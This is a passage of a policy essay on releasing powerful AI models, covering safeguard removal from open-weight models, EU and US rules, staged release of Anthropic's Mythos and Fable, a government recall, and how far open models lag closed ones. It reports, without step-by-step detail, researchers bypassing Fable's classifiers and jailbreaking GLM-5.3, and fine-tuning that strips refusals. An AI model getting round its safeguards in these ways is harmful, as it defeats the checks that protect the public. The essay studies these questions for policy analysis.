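In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how much a model's dangerous capabilities increase when its safeguards are removed. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, and found that the gap between the safeguarded and modified versions grew with model size. If this pattern continues, tests of open models as released will become more misleading as the models get larger.

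OpenAI's experiment was designed to meet this objection by testing modified versions. But it covered only the modifications OpenAI thought of and could make in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small, that their software for running the model was simple, and that a longer return to general training might have restored knowledge OpenAI had filtered out. Better software might also overcome the poor time management that held the model back in cybersecurity.

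METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions deliberately excluded the case where a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then releases the resulting model. The start-up could make the model more dangerous without bad intentions, and people who couldn't have done the retraining themselves could download it.

Time may limit this danger as well as create it. A team able to retrain a model on that scale in 2027 would probably start with the best open model available then, and gpt-oss might be a poor choice by that point. If so, the gaps in OpenAI's test would matter less for gpt-oss than for its successors, each of which would need a new test.

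Developers would need to worry less about derivatives if safeguards could survive retraining. The *Framework* regards filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, because neither prompting nor further training can bring out knowledge a model never had unless someone supplies it. But when OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of some biological material, the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This may not contradict the *Framework*, since halving the material is much milder than removing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved problems and says that research on safety tools made for open-weight models is still limited.

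### The European rule for people who modify models

Most proposals for regulating open models focus on the original developer at the time of release. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on some people who change a model later.

Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, test it against attack and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. gpt-oss-120b probably falls below this line. If each H100 chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate, the training run comes to:

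2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a third of the limit, so European law would not have required OpenAI's worst-case test unless regulators had singled the model out on other grounds.

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the change is significant enough. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest a rough test of whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

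A third of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b is 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The biology start-up that OpenAI left out of its test might well spend that much on further training, and the European rule would then make it answerable for the model it published. The rule thus covers some of the later training that a test before release can't.

But the rule doesn't cover cheap changes. At the same price of $2 per chip-hour, the $200 that undid Llama 2's safety training would buy 100 chip-hours, one seven-thousandth of the threshold for gpt-oss. The rule can also miss a series of small changes. If five companies in turn each retrained a model with a fifth of its original computing, together they would use as much as the first developer did, but none would cross the one-third line. And a criminal who retrains a model in private is unlikely to report it.

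The Commission had practical reasons for setting the threshold so high. Thousands of people fine-tune open models, mostly for harmless purposes, and a rule that made each of them a provider would be impossible to enforce and would discourage useful work. But the amount of computing used to change a model is a much better measure of the effort involved than of the danger.

### Monitoring first in the United States

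In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models yet. According to Toh and Jain's summary of its report, the evidence did not justify restrictions, but the government should build the capacity to monitor these models and to act if their capabilities grew.

This advice suits the problem of small steps better than testing each release, because a government that watches the whole field can notice a cumulative change that no single developer would report. It also avoids restricting useful models on the basis of speculation. But it lets the government act only on future releases. *Beyond the Binary* similarly objects that without tests in advance, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous line only after someone has misused it.

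The political basis for the advice soon disappeared. NTIA had written its report under an executive order by President Biden, which also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and that July the White House published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary*, dated the same month, found no enforceable American framework specifically for developing or releasing them. Zhang observed in June 2026 that NTIA and Britain's AISI had both recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that neither country had a clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

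### Tiers and zones

*Beyond the Binary* appeared as a paper in February 2026 but was written six days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. It proposes making a model's openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded agreed safety thresholds but had clear scientific value, developers would offer it only to verified researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank screen the people who use their records. Other researchers could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

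The proposal leaves the thresholds to government safety institutes and outside experts, so we can't yet tell which tier gpt-oss would belong in. Its middle tier resembles Meta's arrangement for LLaMA, which leaked about a week after Meta announced it. Biobanks have an advantage here because a leaked medical record doesn't give strangers a tool they can improve and pass on. The closed environment is safer because the developer never hands over the files.

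Toh and Jain would give the decision to regulators instead of developers. Their scheme rates a model on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves and its intended use, and the highest rating determines its tier. Nobody outside could download a model in the top tier.

The *Framework* sorts releases into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full if the remaining risk is acceptable even for versions that other people have modified. The developer should restrict or stage access to a yellow model, and should not publish a red one until it has reduced the risk. Because the green test covers modified versions, it would require something like OpenAI's experiment before any frontier release.

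Developers are meant to choose a model's zone without scores, by weighing how people will use it, who might misuse it and what it can do against society's ability to withstand the harm. Considering society's ability to withstand harm allows a threshold to rise as defences improve, which seems sensible. But the method leaves so much to judgement that two developers could put the same model in different zones, and METR's objection to OpenAI's undisclosed criteria would apply here too.

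If a published model turns out to be red, the *Framework* accepts that nobody can reverse the release and relies on measures across the wider ecosystem. Hosting sites can check users and remove dangerous derivatives, and developers can share warnings about misuse. As with Stable Diffusion, these measures make copies harder to find but don't eliminate them.

The *Framework* also recommends matching scrutiny to a model's distance from the best closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, and those well below them would get a lighter check. This saves effort but brings back the moving baseline. As closed models improve, an open model with a given dangerous ability falls further behind them and qualifies for less scrutiny, even though it is just as dangerous. To guard against this, the *Framework* asks developers to review periodically whether the cumulative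 trend calls for a different threshold. Each developer would have to do this voluntarily and consider the total risk, including what its competitors had contributed.

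## Restricted releases of 2026 and the open models that follow

In 2026 the leading American developers returned to releasing models in stages, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, but this time they kept the weights private. A developer could therefore restrict access again as well as widen it, and a government could order it to do so, as the US government ordered Anthropic to in June. Meanwhile, Chinese developers continued to publish open-weight models, so the value of holding back a closed model depended on how soon one of these could match its capabilities.

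### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner doesn't allow, such as reading private files. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic worried the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. The company therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that could find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

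Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover the partners' use.

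On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic released the next version under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Small AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block requests that involve finding or exploiting software flaws, including many that are probably harmless. Anthropic made Fable available to everyone, but Mythos only to a few Glasswing partners.

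| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, for defensive work |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, after security checks |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | The general public |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 | The general public again |

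Later versions kept the same split. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current model is available to security teams and life scientists who pass a verification programme. By default, Anthropic stores their exchanges for 30 days to look for misuse. Prices now start at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what the first partners paid.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic received an order under US export control law, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models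 stayed available.

The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

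Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from that result. But if the result is right, the recall took little away from attackers, because no American order can switch off the open-weight Kimi.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let Mythos 5 return first, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", GovConWire reported.

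Anthropic stopped all use of Fable, changed its safeguards and turned it back on within 19 days, but nobody could take back what the model had already produced. Customers kept the code it had written and any flaws it had found for them, and anyone who had saved its answers could still train another model on them. The 30-day record let Anthropic look for misuse that had occurred during those three days, but not undo it.

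The recall was also blunt, because an order aimed at foreigners cut off what was, by Anthropic's account, a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started to rely on the model. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it objected that the order had no transparent process set out in law.

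### Approval before release

Ten days before the recall, President Trump had signed an executive order asking for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licence requirement. Just Security, a forum on national security law, noted that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new act of Congress to create one. The Commerce Department used an existing statute, export control law.

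Within two weeks, this affected OpenAI, which had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 but instead gave it to a small group of partners at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had approved these partners, while OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government about their participation. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI's restricted stage thus lasted about two weeks, compared with nine weeks for the first Mythos-class model.

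The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June recall made every later request hard to refuse. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reaches a similar view. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, since OpenAI changed a launch plan without any legal order. Anthropic has also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

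The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a scheme built on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That is true of Chinese developers, but the framework also leaves out open models from American developers. The government therefore gets an advance look at closed models, which it could still recall after release, but not at open models, which nobody could recall.

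### Measuring the open–closed lag

How much a restricted stage achieves depends on the open–closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match what a closed one could already do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. For cyber skills, AISI has its own tests and Epoch AI has a separate index, whose latest result is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis measured how long open models took to match particular closed ones.

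| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Programming, research and office work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

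Epoch AI calculates how far open models lag behind closed ones on each day. It takes the highest-scoring open model as of that day and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months from January 1 to May 28.

Epoch AI's "not clearly better" standard is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

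Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on April 20, scores 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scores 153.5. On the stricter rule, Kimi was at least five months behind when it was published. On the generous one, the two might count as level, since each score has a margin of error of several points. The lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as a model almost seven months older. The network had no defenders, so neither result shows how the model would do against a well-guarded company. AISI may also have slightly underrated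 the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Researchers compared scores on 17 benchmarks and measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Open developers may be training towards the public tests, or failing to remove the questions from their training data. Some of the difference may also arise because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured copy scores lower.

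The measured lag depends on the method as much as on the test. DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same thresholds as OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after it. Cloutier and colleagues used a combined score and found that DeepSeek needed another four months and an updated R1 to match o1-preview, a lag of 8.5 months.

I would be cautious about any trend in these numbers.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over five months. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities was shrinking, while in the comparison of 17 benchmarks the general lag was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues think that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI, but they chose where each era begins. They also report that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their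 tests, though they still prefer Fable for their own work.

These estimates all leave out models that developers have not released. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 51 days before the first partners got access to it and 114 days before the public got Fable. If they are right, a lag of six to seven months from the first restricted use is about eight to nine months from the end of training. Distillation may be one reason the lag is so short, and a model that stays inside the company is much harder to distil.

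### Has an open model caught up with Mythos?

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and also staged its release, though briefly. Selected security partners got the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and KrASIA reported that Zhipu would delay the public release by about two weeks for more safety checks. The weights were public by the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

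Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". In June the company had expected many other developers to reach that level in six to twelve months. Barry's estimate is less dramatic, since counting back six to seven months from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

Much of the disagreement is probably about which skill to compare. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8 for Mythos 5, but only 54.4 per cent on a test of turning flaws into working exploits, against 78 for Mythos 5. Epoch AI's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit building, so it gives most weight to the skill in which GLM-5.3 is weaker. The expected lag is therefore shorter for finding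 flaws than for carrying out finished attacks.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the exact figure matters little here, because people who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

### How much time a restricted stage buys

Suppose an open model matches a closed one six to seven months after the closed model's first restricted use, and the restricted stage lasts three months:

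- Head start for the vetted partners: 6 to 7 months
- Head start for everyone else: 6 − 3 = 3 months, to 7 − 3 = 4 months

A longer restricted stage keeps the model from careless or malicious customers for longer, but it shortens ordinary defenders' head start by the same amount. If a 30-day government review also delayed general access, and nothing else changed, that head start would fall to two or three months.

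The real dates are close to those in this example. Fable returned for good on July 1, 85 days after the first partners got Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 counts as an open equivalent, the partners had access for a little under five months before it came out, and the public for about two.

For cybersecurity, even two months is an overestimate, because Fable's classifiers block requests to find software flaws and so the public did not get that capability. A hospital's security team that had no place in Glasswing or a verification programme may not have been able to use it freely until Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which made it available to attackers on the same day.

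### What defenders can do in that time

The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first weeks. Anthropic reports that the slow work now is checking each flaw, telling the software's maintainers, and writing and distributing a fix. Partners use the model to write fixes and to check new code before release, and Anthropic has said it will shift its support toward these uses.

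A published fix can also help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the Firefox browser, whose developer publishes some fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases for about $1,000 each. A head start that ends when a fix is published is therefore incomplete, because users are safe only once they have installed the update. Software makers can gain time by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and users installing it.

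Restricted release also limits how many defenders can use a model. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, or one for every thousand if the number needing them is 200,000. Those members maintain software that many others use, so a single repair can protect millions of people who never used the model. Such repairs help much less with an old system that one hospital runs and nobody updates.

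Open models can reach the defenders whom a vetted programme leaves out. Zhipu has published a record of 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic named Papadatos replies, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, at least for the period between the release of a fix and its installation.

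### Slowing the followers with chip controls

The United States can't stop Chinese developers from publishing weights, but it may be able to slow their training. Many can't import Nvidia chips, so they rent them in foreign data centres. Since November 19 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to rented chips abroad.

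To illustrate how this might affect the lag, suppose Moonshot were the only open developer and each new model matched closed models from four months earlier. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from four months to ten before the next model reset it, averaging seven. With a release every 12 months, it would grow from four to 16, averaging ten. Doubling the interval would give defenders an average of three more months, and more if each new model also started further behind.

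The real gain would probably be smaller, because Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models in between. Zhipu was already under US trade restrictions when it released GLM-5.3. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, and it comes from people close to a company that would like the rule removed.

### Who chooses the first users

Staged access gives someone the power to decide who benefits first. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, and the first group included several of the richest companies in the world. There was good reason to include them, since they maintain software that billions of people use. But smaller firms had to compete without the model and could not appeal the decision.

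Critics worry more about the government's role. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, an administration could secretly give one political party trusted-partner access before an election and deny it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a rival's in which the president's family had invested. The group offers no evidence that either has happened. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

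Foreign users have even less say. When Mythos 5 returned on June 26, only American organisations got access, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could shift sales to Chinese developers. A foreign company that lost Fable overnight has a reason to prefer a model it can keep on its own servers, even a weaker one. If a government recalls closed models too readily, it may therefore push customers towards open models, which it can't recall.
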